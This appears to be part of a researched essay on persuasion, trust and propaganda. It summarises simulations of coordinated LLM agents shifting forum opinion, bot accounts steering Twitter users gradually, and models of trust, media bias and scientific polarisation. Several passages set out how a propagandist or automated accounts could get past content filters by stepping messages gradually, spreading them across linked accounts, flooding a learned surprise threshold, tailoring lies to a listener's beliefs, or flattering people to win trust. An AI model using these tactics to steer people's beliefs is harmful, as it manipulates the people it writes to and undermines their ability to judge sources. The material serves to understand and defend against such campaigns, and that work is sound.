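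AI makes gradual persuasion easier to sustain, because software can keep many accounts on the same strategy for months. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), He, Shen and colleagues, including Digico's lead author David Bossens, tested coordinated AI accounts on a simulated discussion forum. Language models played 200 users, with profiles based on real Reddit histories, and 80 AI agents argued against the majority view for 50 rounds. With the AI agents, 35% of users opposed capitalism, compared with 2% in a run without them. The share against abortion rose from 7.5% to 20%. The share against feminism rose by only half a point, and most of the users who stopped supporting it ended up with no clear position.

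The AI agents in this experiment argued for fixed positions, so the experiment shows what a blunt campaign can do but doesn't test gradual steering. He and colleagues attribute the differences between topics to the strength of the consensus, and describe the consensus on capitalism as weak. Yet in the runs without AI agents, support for capitalism finished at 89%, a larger majority than on abortion or feminism. The size of the shifts is also uncertain because language models imitate human belief change poorly.

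The experiment gives better evidence on whether people return to their old views. When the researchers removed the AI agents after 10 rounds, opinion on abortion went most of the way back to where it would have been without them. When they removed the agents after 30 rounds, the shift lasted as well as if the agents had stayed, probably because users who had changed their minds were by then persuading each other. If so, people's tendency to return to their old views offers little protection once enough of the people around them have changed theirs too.

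### Does it work on people?

In *Mitigating the Backfire Effect Using Pacing and Leading*, Yang, Qureshi and Zaman (2020) tested gradual persuasion on 1,336 Twitter users with anti-immigration views. Each user followed one of three automated accounts that posed as British men. One account posted pro-immigration tweets every day for three months. Another posted anti-immigration tweets in the first month, ambivalent ones in the second and pro-immigration ones in the third. The third account was a control and posted nothing during that time. The two active accounts also liked the tweets of a random half of their followers. All three accounts were silent in the fourth month.

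The researchers measured how often followers used the word "illegals", which they took as a sign of extreme anti-immigration sentiment. The table shows how many tweets per 10,000 contained the word, calculated from the researchers' published counts.

| What the account did | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 (silent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 28 | 21 | 34 | 15 |
| Argued from the start | 23 | 25 | 42 | 26 |
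| Shifted gradually | 31 | 29 | 56 | 30 |
| Argued and liked followers' tweets | 37 | 39 | 59 | 33 |
| Shifted gradually and liked followers' tweets | 28 | 16 | 41 | 27 |

Gradual persuasion did best in the second month, but only among followers whose tweets the account liked. Without the likes, it did no better than arguing from the start, and in the third month it did significantly worse. By then, even the gradual account that liked tweets had no significant advantage over one that simply argued, and its followers used the word no less often than the control group did. The differences between the four approaches disappeared once the accounts went silent.

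This is weak support for the models. The benefit came while the account was posting moderate messages, and Yang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the month of agreement beforehand was necessary. They also used only one account for each approach, so something else about an account could have affected the results, and the control group had just 107 people. The word count measures how people talk, which can change without any change in belief. It also rose in every group in the third month, probably because of the US government shutdown over border wall funding.

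Research on requests studies whether people agree to do something, which doesn't require them to change a belief, though it is sometimes used to support the idea of stepwise persuasion. Freedman and Fraser demonstrated the foot-in-the-door technique in 1966, showing that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a bigger one. JoVE, a publisher of teaching material on psychology experiments, also describes the door-in-the-face technique, in which people who have refused a large request are more likely to grant a smaller one. The success of this second technique suggests that starting small isn't always the best approach.

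The most important unknown is whether people's latitude of acceptance moves with their beliefs. The models assume it does, immediately and completely. If a woman who has moved from 6 to 4 still finds 2 as objectionable as she did at the start, the campaign will stall. An experimenter could test this by randomly assigning people to see the same final message with or without a series of intermediate ones, and measuring their beliefs at each stage and again some months later.

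### What a filter would need to catch drift

A filter that compares messages only with current beliefs cannot detect a gradual campaign, because every step looks like ordinary mild disagreement. To catch it, the filter would need a record of what the recipient used to believe. Suppose a platform saves a recipient's position on the day it switches the filter on, and uses the cognitive cascade curve to measure every later message against that position. If she starts at 6 and sees each message ten times, she will almost certainly accept 5 and 4. But she will have only a 17% chance of accepting 3, and about a 0.3% chance of accepting 2, so the campaign will usually stop at 4.

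This fixed baseline would also stop ordinary learning at the same point. The woman who thinks burglary is rising might accept, after seeing several years of police figures, that it has fallen. On the 0 to 9 scale, she would move from 7 to 2 in small steps, just as a target of propaganda would. A filter with a baseline of 7 would still place the accurate view five points away after she had accepted it, and would keep hiding posts that support it.

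A platform could update the baseline slowly, for example by comparing each message with what the recipient believed a year ago. This would slow persuasion without limiting how far it could eventually go. If the filter allowed messages up to two points from last year's belief, a propagandist could move someone two points straight away, two more after a year and another two after the second year, so a six-point shift would take just over two years. The delay might defeat a campaign with an election deadline, but an operator with automated accounts could wait. A well-supported correction of the same size would take just as long.

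The filter could also check whether a sender's position has drifted. The institution in the gradual plan and the gradual account on Twitter both reversed their positions in a short time, which would be visible in their posts. But people who honestly change their minds leave a similar record, so drift would justify a closer look more than an automatic penalty. A propagandist could also avoid this check by using six accounts, each with a fixed position one point further along than the last, and steering the recipient from one to the next. The filter would then have to examine the whole sequence of messages she received and work out whether the accounts were connected.

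An insincerity penalty would work better here than a recipient-conflict penalty, if anyone could apply it. A propagandist who believes 0 and sends 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 departs from their own belief by a total of 15 points, whereas a blunt message of 0 is sincere and incurs no penalty. Hegselmann and colleagues considered a similar moral rule, which would require people to state only opinions close to their own. They doubted that anyone would want to forbid every departure, because it can be reasonable to argue from a premise one doesn't share, and they pointed out that any looser limit leaves some room for steering. A falsehood penalty avoids the problem of drift because it compares messages with the evidence, which doesn't change when the recipient's belief does.

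Gradual messages can also get true beliefs past a filter. Rabb and colleagues conclude that, in their model, anyone trying to correct a conspiracy belief would have to do it gradually, and acknowledge that this raises difficult ethical questions. A health agency trying to persuade someone at 6 on "COVID is a hoax" would have to begin with messages at 5 and 4, which it believes are wrong. A filter with a fixed baseline would also stop the agency's campaign at 4.

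## Simulated agents that treat surprising messages as lies

A gradual campaign gets past a filter whose tolerance for disagreement never changes. A filter could instead learn from recent messages how much disagreement is normal, and treat only messages that exceed that level as suspect. In *A Reputation Game Simulation*, Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022) gave simulated agents this kind of filter. Instead of escalating gradually, a propagandist could weaken it by repeating a wild exaggeration until exaggeration seemed normal.

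### How the reputation game works

In the reputation game, three to five agents gossip about how honest they all are. In each conversation, one agent picks a partner and an agent to discuss, and both partners state an opinion on that agent's honesty. Each agent has a fixed rate of honesty, which is how often it reports its real opinion. When it lies, it usually tries to improve its own reputation, help agents who speak well of it or damage those who don't. Each lie has a 10% chance of making the agent "blush", which proves to the listener that the statement was a lie.

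An agent stores its opinion of another agent as two numbers, the honest statements and the lies it thinks that agent has made:

reputation = (honest statements + 1) / (honest statements + lies + 2)

An unknown agent has a reputation of 0.5, and one with three honest statements and no lies has 0.8. The counts of honest statements and lies define a Beta distribution, a curve showing how likely each rate of honesty is, from 0 to 1. The curve gets narrower as the counts grow. One honest statement and one lie give the same reputation as 50 of each, but the opinion based on 50 of each is much firmer. The model can therefore represent how strongly an agent holds a prior belief, which Digico and the cognitive cascade model don't do.

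### From surprise to suspicion

Messages are also pairs of numbers, so a listener can compare the curve in a message with its own. Enßlin and colleagues define surprise as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which measures how much information the listener would take on by replacing its own belief with the one in the message:

surprise = ∫ m(x) ln( m(x) / b(x) ) dx

Here *m* is the curve in the message, *b* is the listener's curve, and *x* is the rate of honesty. The unit is the nit, which is about 1.44 bits. The listener divides the surprise by κ (kappa), its personal scale for what counts as surprising, to get a relative surprise *S*. If the speaker doesn't blush, the listener then calculates:

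chance that the message is honest = 1 / (1 + R × (1/r − 1)), where R = 0.9 × S²/2

The speaker's reputation with the listener is *r*, and *R* is how many times likelier the message would be if it were a lie. The remaining probability is the chance that the speaker is lying. The 0.9 gives the speaker a little credit for not blushing. Because surprise, *S*, is squared, a message that is three times as surprising is nine times as suspicious. The one exception is that listeners always believe a confession, in which a speaker gives itself a worse reputation than the listener had assumed.

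The listener adopts the new information, and credits the speaker with an honest statement, to the extent that it thinks the message is honest. To the extent that it suspects a lie, it ignores the content and counts a lie against the speaker. This is a severe form of belief-based trust updating, because the agents never consider that a speaker might be sincere but mistaken.

### Flooding the surprise test

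In the propaganda experiment, one agent repeatedly told three others, for 75 rounds, that it was extremely honest. It always claimed 1,000 honest statements and no lies, which corresponds to a reputation of 0.999, and it never blushed. The listeners initially gave it reputations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and they couldn't talk to each other.

Listeners without the surprise test, whom Enßlin and colleagues call uncritical, quickly came to think highly of the propagandist. With the test, the sceptical and neutral listeners at first trusted it even less than before. But after five rounds its reputation with them began to rise, most of all with the listener who had been the most sceptical.

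This happens because each listener sets κ to the median of its last ten surprises, divided by √π (about 1.77). Its memory starts with ten moderate values that make κ equal to 1, and the surprise from each new message replaces one of them. After five rounds, half of the remembered surprises come from the propaganda, so the median starts to climb. The listener's distrust doesn't prevent this, because a message it considers an obvious lie counts towards the median as much as any other.

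The table shows how much protection this removes. The figures are calculated from the published equations with each listener's opinion of the speaker fixed at its starting value, although in the simulation those opinions changed from round to round.

| Speaker's reputation with the listener | Surprise of the claim (nits) | Chance it is honest, no surprise test | With the test, κ = 1 | With the test, once all ten remembered surprises are this large |
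|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27.0 | 22% | 0.08% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 53% | 6% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 82% | 30% | 74% |

Once the propaganda fills the listener's memory, the test makes almost no difference to the results. The size of the exaggeration also stops mattering, because a claim exactly as surprising as the last ten always has a relative surprise of √π. The sceptical listener still rates the claim as probably a lie, but a 15% chance that it is honest is enough to shift the listener's opinion when the message counts as much as 1,000 honest statements.

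The damage also extends to other speakers, because each listener has only one κ. Suppose the sceptical listener hears the same boast from a stranger it has no opinion of. Before the flood, it would have given the boast a 6% chance of being honest. Once its memory is full of 27-nit surprises, that chance rises to 94%. Enßlin and colleagues saw something similar in their larger groups, where the reputations of the least honest agents tended to rise and fall together. They call this deception symbiosis and attribute it partly to inflated scales and partly to liars befriending each other more easily.

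The propagandist's reputation eventually fell again with all three listeners. Listeners look for what is new in a message, and after enough repetition the claim contained nothing new, but they still judged it to be mostly lies. The researchers note that the propagandist would have had to keep increasing its claim to prevent this fall. In their later discussion, they say the listeners eventually converted to the propaganda, which fits the middle of the run, when the propagandist's reputation rose, better than the end.

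### Lies built from the listener's own beliefs

Most liars in the game keep a record of what each listener seems to believe, based on what that listener has said, and send back a slightly altered version of it. To decide how far to alter it, a liar picks a level of surprise at random from the range it would expect of honest messages and cuts it to 30% of that value as a precaution. It doesn't know the listener's κ, so it uses its own.

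Suppose a listener thinks Otto, another agent, has made four honest statements and told four lies. Three speakers, each with a reputation of 0.5, tell the listener about Otto, and κ is 1.

| Message about Otto | Otto's reputation according to the message | Surprise (nits) | Chance the listener thinks it is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored lie: 7 honest statements, 4 lies | 0.62 | 0.3 | 96% |
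| Sincere and accurate report: 1 honest statement, 9 lies | 0.17 | 3.4 | 16% |
| Blunt lie: 1,000 honest statements, no lies | 0.999 | 29 | 0.3% |

The surprise test rejects the blunt lie, but it also rejects the accurate report and accepts the tailored lie. The tailored lie is about the average size for a liar in the game. When the listener accepts it, the liar gains twice, because the listener thinks better of Otto and also credits the liar with an honest statement. The next lie can start from the listener's new belief, as in a stepwise campaign against a fixed filter. Liars can also build trust without pushing an opinion, by telling listeners exactly what they already think about agents the liar has no interest in.

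Honest agents can't adjust their statements in this way, and some of them lose reputation as a result. In 100 runs with three ordinary agents, the most honest one told the truth 97% of the time. Its reputation tended to be either about 0.93 or about 0.33. The low values occurred when its real opinions moved away from the group's and the others took the difference for lying. Enßlin and colleagues call this the Cassandra syndrome. It harms true messages in the way Mercier worries about, and it also makes the speaker less credible in later messages.

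The researchers also designed a "smart" listener that can recognise tailored lies. It estimates what the speaker really believes and what the speaker wants it to believe, and becomes more suspicious if a message is closer to what the speaker wants it to believe. This adds an approximate insincerity penalty to the recipient-conflict penalty. The listener infers the speaker's beliefs from earlier messages that it judged to be honest, so a liar who has already fooled it can distort these estimates.

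### When listeners can compare notes

Enßlin and colleagues repeated the propaganda experiment with listeners who honestly told each other what they thought of the propagandist. The neutral and trusting listeners came to trust each other and distrust the propagandist. But the sceptical listener fell out with both of them and ended up accepting the propaganda more than it had when isolated. Its disagreements with them were also surprising, which raised its κ further.

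When the researchers made the sceptical listener smart, it wavered at first, then recognised the propaganda and persuaded the other two to distrust it. This suggests that one agent that is good at detecting lies can protect a small group, as long as the others believe that agent.

These are possible scenarios more than general findings, as the researchers say. They describe one run of each version of the propaganda experiment, and the game is so chaotic that tiny rounding differences between computers changed the later course of some runs. They also call the assumed distributions of surprise for lies and honest messages ad hoc, and leave open how far the results depend on such choices. The effect of flooding on κ is more certain than the resulting reputations, because it follows directly from using the median of recent surprises. The simulation can't show whether people's sense of what is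 surprising works like this.

### One liar among fifty agents

The same three researchers described the framework again in *Simulating Reputation Dynamics and Their Manipulation* (2023) and attributed the agents' vulnerability partly to their limited memory. An agent has to compress what it learns into a few numbers, and loses information each time. For example, it can't remember that two agents accused each other of lying and that at most one of them can be right.

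Kainz, Sulik and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks*, then put one propagandist who always lied among 49 ordinary agents for 300 rounds. In private conversations, the propagandist flattered agents it considered dishonest. In announcements to about five or six agents at a time, it praised itself to those with good reputations. *Manipulative communication in humans and machines*, from the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics, explains that it helps to flatter liars because they lie often and speak well of their friends when they do.

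The propagandist's reputation was commonly above 0.6 and often above 0.95 in networks resembling real social ones, where agents mostly talked to and about those they already knew. An agent that lied just as often but had no special strategy typically had a reputation of about 0.4. The propagandist succeeded even though about one in ten of its lies gave it away.

Both methods were necessary. With a large audience, each did worse alone than the ordinary way of lying. An agent that used only flattery could tailor each message to just one listener, and the others often found it implausible. An agent that used only self-praise learned too little about other agents' beliefs to lie well, so they caught it more often. The problem with flattery depends on sending everyone the same message, which an AI system that writes to each person separately doesn't have to do.

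Kainz and colleagues found that ordinary agents could defeat the propagandist by choosing topics at random instead of returning to familiar ones. Its reputation then fell to around 0.1 in the same type of network. The propagandist remained at the centre of the network, but the other agents spent much of their time discussing each other and learning whom to trust. The change also helped when only a quarter of the agents made it, and those that kept their old habits were deceived less too.

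The researchers attribute this to attention spreading more widely and to weaker echo chambers. Random topics would also reduce the propagandist's share of the messages that set each listener's κ, but the study doesn't separate this from the other effects. The researchers simulate only one propagandist and leave coordinated groups to future work. A group could take up a larger share of the conversation on many topics at once.

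### Who sets the threshold?

If a filter learns its threshold from incoming messages, whoever sends most of them can move it. Using the median offers some protection until an attacker supplies half of the recent messages. With a memory of ten messages, four extreme ones leave the median among the ordinary ones, whereas a single 27-nit message would more than double an average. A longer memory slows the attack but doesn't change the share needed, and automated accounts can send messages cheaply.

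An attacker can also lower the threshold by flooding a listener with agreeable messages, which makes a true but unwelcome message look more like a lie. If a listener's last ten messages were all tailored lies like the one about Otto, its κ would fall from 1 to about 0.17. The accurate report on Otto would then have a 0.6% chance of seeming honest, down from 16%. This follows from the equations, but the researchers didn't test it as a strategy. They did find that the Cassandra syndrome weakened when opinions in the group were more chaotic, and they suggest this was because chaos raised every agent's κ.

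A platform could make such a filter harder to manipulate by counting each sender only once. An attacker would then need many accounts that looked independent. When updating its scale, the filter could also ignore messages it has already judged to be lies. In the propaganda experiment, this would have kept the sceptical listener's κ close to 1, because the listener gave the first claim less than a 0.1% chance of being honest. But the filter would behave much like a fixed one, and would keep discarding true but surprising reports however many arrived.

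## Judging news sources by whether they agree with us

The agents in the reputation game treat a surprising message as a probable lie. A reader can make a similar judgement without suspecting anyone of lying. When a newspaper contradicts her beliefs, she may conclude that its reporters are careless or badly informed, and trust its next story less. This is called belief-based trust updating, and even a reader who follows the rules of probability perfectly will do it.

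### Why disagreement lowers trust

Suppose the woman who thinks burglary is rising is 80% sure of it. Call her view R and the opposite view, that burglary is falling, L. She finds an unfamiliar news site, which she thinks is equally likely to be always right or no better than a coin flip.

The site reports L. A site that is always right would do this only if burglary had fallen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. A coin-flipping site would do it half the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, combines these figures:

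chance that the site is always right = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 29%

If the site had reported R, the 0.2 would have been 0.8, and her trust would have risen from 50% to 62%.

The unwelcome report still lowers her confidence in R from 80% to 57%. This resembles the case of Gil's age, where the hearer had to doubt either her own estimate or Lucy's, except that here she doubts both her own belief and the report.

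The calculation doesn't include the truth about burglary, so her trust changes by the same amount whether or not the report is correct. The table shows her trust after one report.

| Type of site | Her trust if burglary has risen | Her trust if burglary has fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 62% | 29% |
| Coin flip (average) | 45% | 45% |

The habit helps her tell a good site from a useless one when she is right about burglary, but makes her trust the useless one more when she is wrong. If she is right about 80% of the things she is 80% sure of, the habit helps her on average. It harms someone who is 80% sure of many false things.

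A good site could regain her trust by repeating itself, since a coin is unlikely to land the same way every time. If the site publishes a second independent report of L, her trust should rise to 44%, and a third should raise it to 62%. But she gets these figures only if she remembers every report and redoes the calculation from the start. If she just carries forward her latest opinions, the second report lowers her trust again, to 26%, because she has forgotten that the first report caused her doubts about burglary.

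### Do people judge sources this way?

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested this on 131 people, mostly recruited through email lists at Lund University in Sweden. Participants rated a source's reliability from 0 to 10, read a claim by that source, and rated the source again. For example, a nurse might recommend drinking plenty of fluids for a severe cough or, unexpectedly, taking Valium. Unexpected claims lowered the ratings by 1.12 points on average, and expected claims raised them by 0.45.

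In a replication with 79 online workers, expected claims raised the ratings by about as much as before, but unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. The claims may have been less surprising to this group. In parallel experiments with the same materials, people rated the unexpected claims 3.0 out of 10 for convincingness on average in the first study and 4.3 in the replication. Neither group thought the claims were certainly false, so the fall in the first study wasn't a reaction to claims people knew were wrong.

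The loss of trust also carried over to other subjects. In a third experiment, with 416 people, Collins and colleagues didn't mention reliability. Some participants read that Michael had told someone valium was good for a cough, and then read his claim that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks. These participants found the second claim 0.64 points less convincing than people who had first read sensible advice from him about coughs. In the same way, a reader who distrusts the police statistician on burglary would doubt the figures on car theft too.

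Some people do more than discount what an unreliable source says. Participants believed a claim less after learning that it came from such a source, such as a drug addict recommending a cough remedy. A source that has lost enough trust can therefore make people less likely to believe a true claim by stating it.

These were short made-up scenarios about everyday facts, so they don't show how large the effect is in politics or whether it builds up over years of reading the same newspaper.

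### Why outlets slant the news

If readers trust agreeable sources more, a newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy has a reason to agree with them. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, worked out the consequences for a market in which readers care only about the truth and outlets care only about profit. Their basic model has one outlet and goes as follows:

1. The truth is either L or R. All readers think R is more likely.
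2. The outlet is either high-quality, in which case it knows the truth and prints it, or normal. A normal outlet's reporters are usually right but sometimes wrong, and it can print either answer whatever they find. Readers don't know which type it is.
3. Readers see the report and make a decision based on it.
4. Readers may then learn the truth from somewhere else.
5. Readers revise their opinion of the outlet's quality, which determines its future profits.

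Suppose readers are 80% sure of R, and a normal outlet's reporters are right 90% of the time. Readers expect a high-quality outlet to print R 80% of the time. They expect an honest normal outlet to print it only 74% of the time, because its reporters will mistake R for L more often than the reverse. Readers therefore take an R story as a sign of quality. If they never learn the truth, a normal outlet matches the high-quality outlet's 80% by printing R in 6 of every 26 cases in which its reporters found L.

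The more certain readers are, the more the outlet slants. These figures come from the published formula, with reporters who are right 90% of the time:

| How sure readers are of R | Share of L findings that the outlet prints as R |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 23% |

Readers who are 80% sure of their belief expect to lose little by using a slanted outlet, because they think it will be right 88% of the time, compared with 90% for an honest one. But nearly all the harm comes when they are mistaken. If the truth is L, the outlet reports this only 69% of the time, even though its reporters know it 90% of the time.

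The slant doesn't even improve the outlet's reputation, because readers in the model know that normal outlets slant and give no extra credit for an R story. The outlet can't stop slanting just by promising to be honest. If readers believed the promise, they would again take R stories as a sign of quality, and the outlet would want to print more of them. Gentzkow and Shapiro proved that when readers think high-quality outlets are rare, a rule requiring honest reporting would make the outlet better off and leave readers no worse off.

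As a historical example, they cite Jessie Daniel Ames, who wrote in 1938 that newspaper editors in the American South personally opposed lynching but printed the views of the people who provided their revenue. This is clear evidence that outlets suppress unwelcome views, but weaker evidence for the model, since those readers may have wanted agreement more than accuracy.

### What reduces the slant

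The main remedy in the model is for readers to find out the truth. A normal outlet that prints R when the truth is L then loses its reputation completely, because a high-quality outlet would never make that mistake. Suppose readers in the example think the outlet has a 50% chance of being high-quality, its profits rise in proportion to its reputation, and it has no prior opinion of its own. The equations then imply that it stops slanting once readers have a 17% chance of learning the truth about each story. If the outlet shares its readers' confidence in R, the threshold is just under 30%.

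Unwelcome news can even improve an outlet's reputation if it proves correct. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, a summary of the research for general readers, notes that surprising reports increase readers' confidence in a source if they turn out to be true. In the example, if the outlet was slanting as in the table and the truth came out, a correct L story would raise its reputation from 50% to 59%, while a correct R story would raise it only to 52%.

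Rival outlets can provide this check. Gentzkow and Shapiro modelled this by adding competitors that learn the truth after the first outlet publishes and then print their own reports. As the number of competitors grows, readers become more likely to see a correction, and with enough competitors the slant disappears. This works only if the competitors are independent. If one company owns them all, they confirm whatever the first outlet said, and adding more makes no difference.

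The result also depends on each outlet's audience. An outlet whose audience is evenly split between the two views reports honestly, because whatever it gained with one half by slanting a story, it would lose with the other. But readers can sort themselves between outlets, with one slanting towards R for an R audience and another towards L for an L audience. Each group then prefers its own outlet, even though its members want only the truth. For example, a reader who is 80% sure of R expects to be right 88% of the time if she follows the R outlet and 74% of the time if she follows the L outlet.

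The evidence fits these predictions, though much of it is indirect. People can quickly check weather forecasts, and when forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. Sport is a better test because fans care about the result. If newspapers slanted the news simply to please readers, the *New York Times* sports editor should have favoured both of New York's football teams. Between 1994 and 2000, allowing for the betting odds, the editor picked the Giants more often than the average team but the Jets less often.

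To examine the effect of competition, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared how much speaking time local television news gave George W. Bush and Al Gore before the 2000 election in 58 American markets. Imbalance was lower by about a third of a standard deviation (the typical spread between markets) for each additional station that broadcast news. This is a correlation, and equal speaking time isn't the same as accuracy. The comparison also doesn't show whether the unbalanced stations leaned towards what their viewers already believed, which is the model's central claim.

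### Does the habit make readers more accurate?

Even if outlets don't slant their reports, a reader might do better to leave her trust in a source unchanged than to adjust it by whether the source agrees with her. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) uses simulations to compare ways of judging the quality of evidence. One is outcome-based updating, which raises or lowers trust in a source according to whether its past reports proved correct. Doctors can judge a pregnancy test this way because they eventually learn who was pregnant. Belief-based updating, which adjusts trust by whether a report fits what the recipient already believes, is for cases in which nobody learns whether the report was correct, or not in time.

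In the belief-based simulations, each agent received ten reports from one source about whether a claim was true. The agents started by assuming that each report had a two-thirds chance of being right, while the source's actual reliability varied from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). Some agents revised their trust after each report, and others kept it fixed. The two groups were about equally accurate, though the agents that revised their trust did slightly worse when the source was reliable.

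Neither kind of agent could cope with a source that was usually wrong. An agent with no other information starts by trusting the source a little, so it moves towards the first false reports. Later false reports then agree with what it believes, so it trusts the source more. A propagandist who lies consistently would benefit from this.

Belief-based updating helped agents that started with some relevant knowledge. When Hahn and colleagues gave agents information about how often claims of this kind were true, those that revised their trust in the source became more accurate than those that didn't, and they estimated the source's reliability better. Errors were still large under many conditions.

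von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, called the earlier results "disastrous" and looked for benefits over time. They simulated groups of 50 agents for 50 steps, with a claim that was always true. Some agents could tell each other what they believed, while others received the same evidence but worked alone. Like the forgetful reader above, the agents updated on one report at a time.

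When the evidence was right 66% of the time, agents that both communicated and revised their trust were closest to the truth after about 20 steps, but communicating agents with fixed trust later overtook them. Revising trust helped most groups reach the right answer quickly, but it left others permanently divided, because agents on the wrong side came to treat opposing reports as evidence for their own view. When the evidence was right 90% of the time, all the agents approached the truth, and those that communicated and revised their trust did so fastest. When it was right only 33% of the time, they moved towards the false answer just as readily.

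Speed can matter more than eventual accuracy. Von Sydow and colleagues give the example of deciding whether there is a tiger in the forest. Judging sources by whether they agree with us may likewise give people a useful early advantage against propaganda before an election, provided that most of the evidence they receive is sound. If a campaign supplies most of that evidence, the same habit deceives them faster. Von Sydow and colleagues also say they couldn't fully agree on how to interpret the results.

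### How small biases become large gaps in trust

The agents in these simulations have no political leanings. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2023) studies readers who have such leanings and never find out the truth about any story. Each reader forms a rough judgement of every story from experience or common sense, and learns which sources to trust by how well their reports match her judgements over a long period. Her judgements lean slightly towards one party, but she is certain they are unbiased.

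Accuracy in this model means correlation with the truth, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. Bias means correlation with the conservative position, so a liberal bias is negative. In the simplest version, a reader's long-run trust in a source is:

trust = source's accuracy + (reader's bias × source's bias) / accuracy of the reader's own judgement

Suppose two readers' own judgements have an accuracy of only 0.2. One reader has a bias of 0.15 and the other −0.15.

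| Source | Accuracy | Bias | Conservative reader's trust | Liberal reader's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Conservative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Liberal | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Both readers trust a mediocre source on their own side more than a much better neutral one. The gap in trust is so large because their judgement is poor and they know it. A reader with an accuracy of 0.2 expects even a perfect source to have a correlation of only 0.2 with her judgements. When the conservative source has a correlation of 0.175 with a conservative reader's judgements, she concludes that it is nearly perfect, although much of the match comes from their shared bias. If her judgement had an accuracy of 0.6, she would trust the conservative source at 0.625 and prefer the neutral one.

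The result assumes that readers are certain they are neutral. Gentzkow and colleagues cite research showing that people underestimate their biases, and find that the main results still hold if readers admit to a small bias. A reader who could estimate her bias correctly could allow for it.

Reading more widely doesn't necessarily reduce disagreement. In one version of the model, readers can choose from a liberal, a neutral and a conservative source. If their biases are small enough, they all choose the neutral source when they can follow only one. When they follow all three, they give extra weight to the one on their own side and end up disagreeing more. Readers with larger biases, who would choose a partisan source if they could follow only one, disagree less when they follow all three.

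Gentzkow and colleagues also found that competition can increase media bias, whereas in the 2005 model it reduced bias. The two results are compatible because competitors in the earlier model discouraged bias by revealing the truth, while readers in the later one can compare reports only with their own judgement, so a new outlet can win their trust by sharing their bias. The later model is probably the better guide to subjects on which the facts seldom become clear.

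### When the discounted evidence is real

Scientists can run experiments and share the data, which might make them less vulnerable. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) tested this with a simulated community of 2 to 20 scientists choosing between two treatments. The scientists know that treatment A works half the time, but they don't know whether treatment B is better or worse. B actually works slightly more often. Scientists who think B is better test it and share their results honestly with everyone.

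Each scientist has a degree of confidence in B between 0 and 1. When she receives data from a colleague, she discounts it more the further the colleague's confidence is from hers. A setting called *m* controls how steeply the discount increases. With *m* at 2, for example, she ignores data from anyone whose confidence differs from hers by 0.5 or more. This is a recipient-conflict penalty on the source, because it depends on what the colleague believes, regardless of the data.

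Without the penalty, the scientists always reached a consensus, usually the correct one. With it, across all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 50% of runs ended in lasting division, 40% in a correct consensus and 10% in a false one. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because the figures depend on the choice of settings, but the direction of the effect is firmer. A steeper penalty produced more division and left more scientists with the false belief. Even a penalty too mild to cause permanent division made consensus take two or three times as long.

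One of their examples shows how the division develops. A scientist with a confidence of 0.6 tests B ten times and gets seven successes, which raises her confidence to 0.88. A colleague at 0.3 sees the same results but discounts them, and moves only to 0.45. If he had accepted them in full, he would have reached 0.68 and begun testing B himself. The gap between them has grown from 0.3 to 0.43, so he will discount her next results more heavily, even though the first ones moved him towards her view.

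O'Connor and Weatherall compare this to the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, in which two groups of doctors see similar patients and read the same research but distrust each other's evidence. They suggest that a neutral group could review the research, since each side might trust people whose beliefs are closer to its own.

Discounting can only do harm in this community because nobody lies, but it can help when some sources spread propaganda. O'Connor and Weatherall give the example of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Cigarette companies set it up in 1954, supposedly to investigate the health effects of smoking, and it selectively shared misleading results. They also describe a simulation by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which one biased agent keeps producing distorted data. The other scientists did considerably better when they could give less weight to sources whose data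 looked unlikely given their own beliefs. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that a recipient-conflict penalty can protect people from a propagandist.

The protection depended on the scientists in that simulation having evidence of their own, which tied their beliefs to the facts before they used those beliefs to judge anyone else. Even then, it failed for some scientists, who accepted the biased data early on and afterwards found it plausible and the honest data suspicious.

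O'Connor and Weatherall suggest another test, which is to distrust sources whose evidence persistently differs from that of most other sources. This doesn't rely on one reader's beliefs, but someone with enough automated accounts could control most of the sources.

### What flattery earns

Readers who defend against propaganda by lowering their trust in sources that disagree with them penalise honest people with unwelcome news as well as propagandists. They also reward anyone who tells them what they already think. The reader described earlier believes that every source is either always right or as accurate as a coin flip. Suppose two sources report on five separate questions. She is 80% sure of her answer to each, and she is right about four. One source is always right, so it contradicts her once. The other is a flatterer that knows nothing about the questions but knows her opinions, and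 it agrees with her every time. Each source then tells her that she is wrong about a sixth question.

| | Always right | Flatterer |
|---|---|---|
| Her trust at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Her trust after five reports | 72% | 91% |
| Her confidence in her sixth answer, before the report | 80% | 80% |
| Her confidence in it afterwards | 39% | 15% |

The flatterer can now change her mind more easily than a source that has never made a mistake. A propagandist could exploit this like the liars in the reputation game, who built trust by agreeing with listeners on subjects that didn't matter to them.

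The reader is vulnerable because she hasn't considered that a source might be copying her opinions. If she had, she would give a source less credit for agreeing with her, as readers do in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model. In that model, a mixed audience keeps an outlet honest, but it wouldn't restrain an automated account, which can write to each reader separately.

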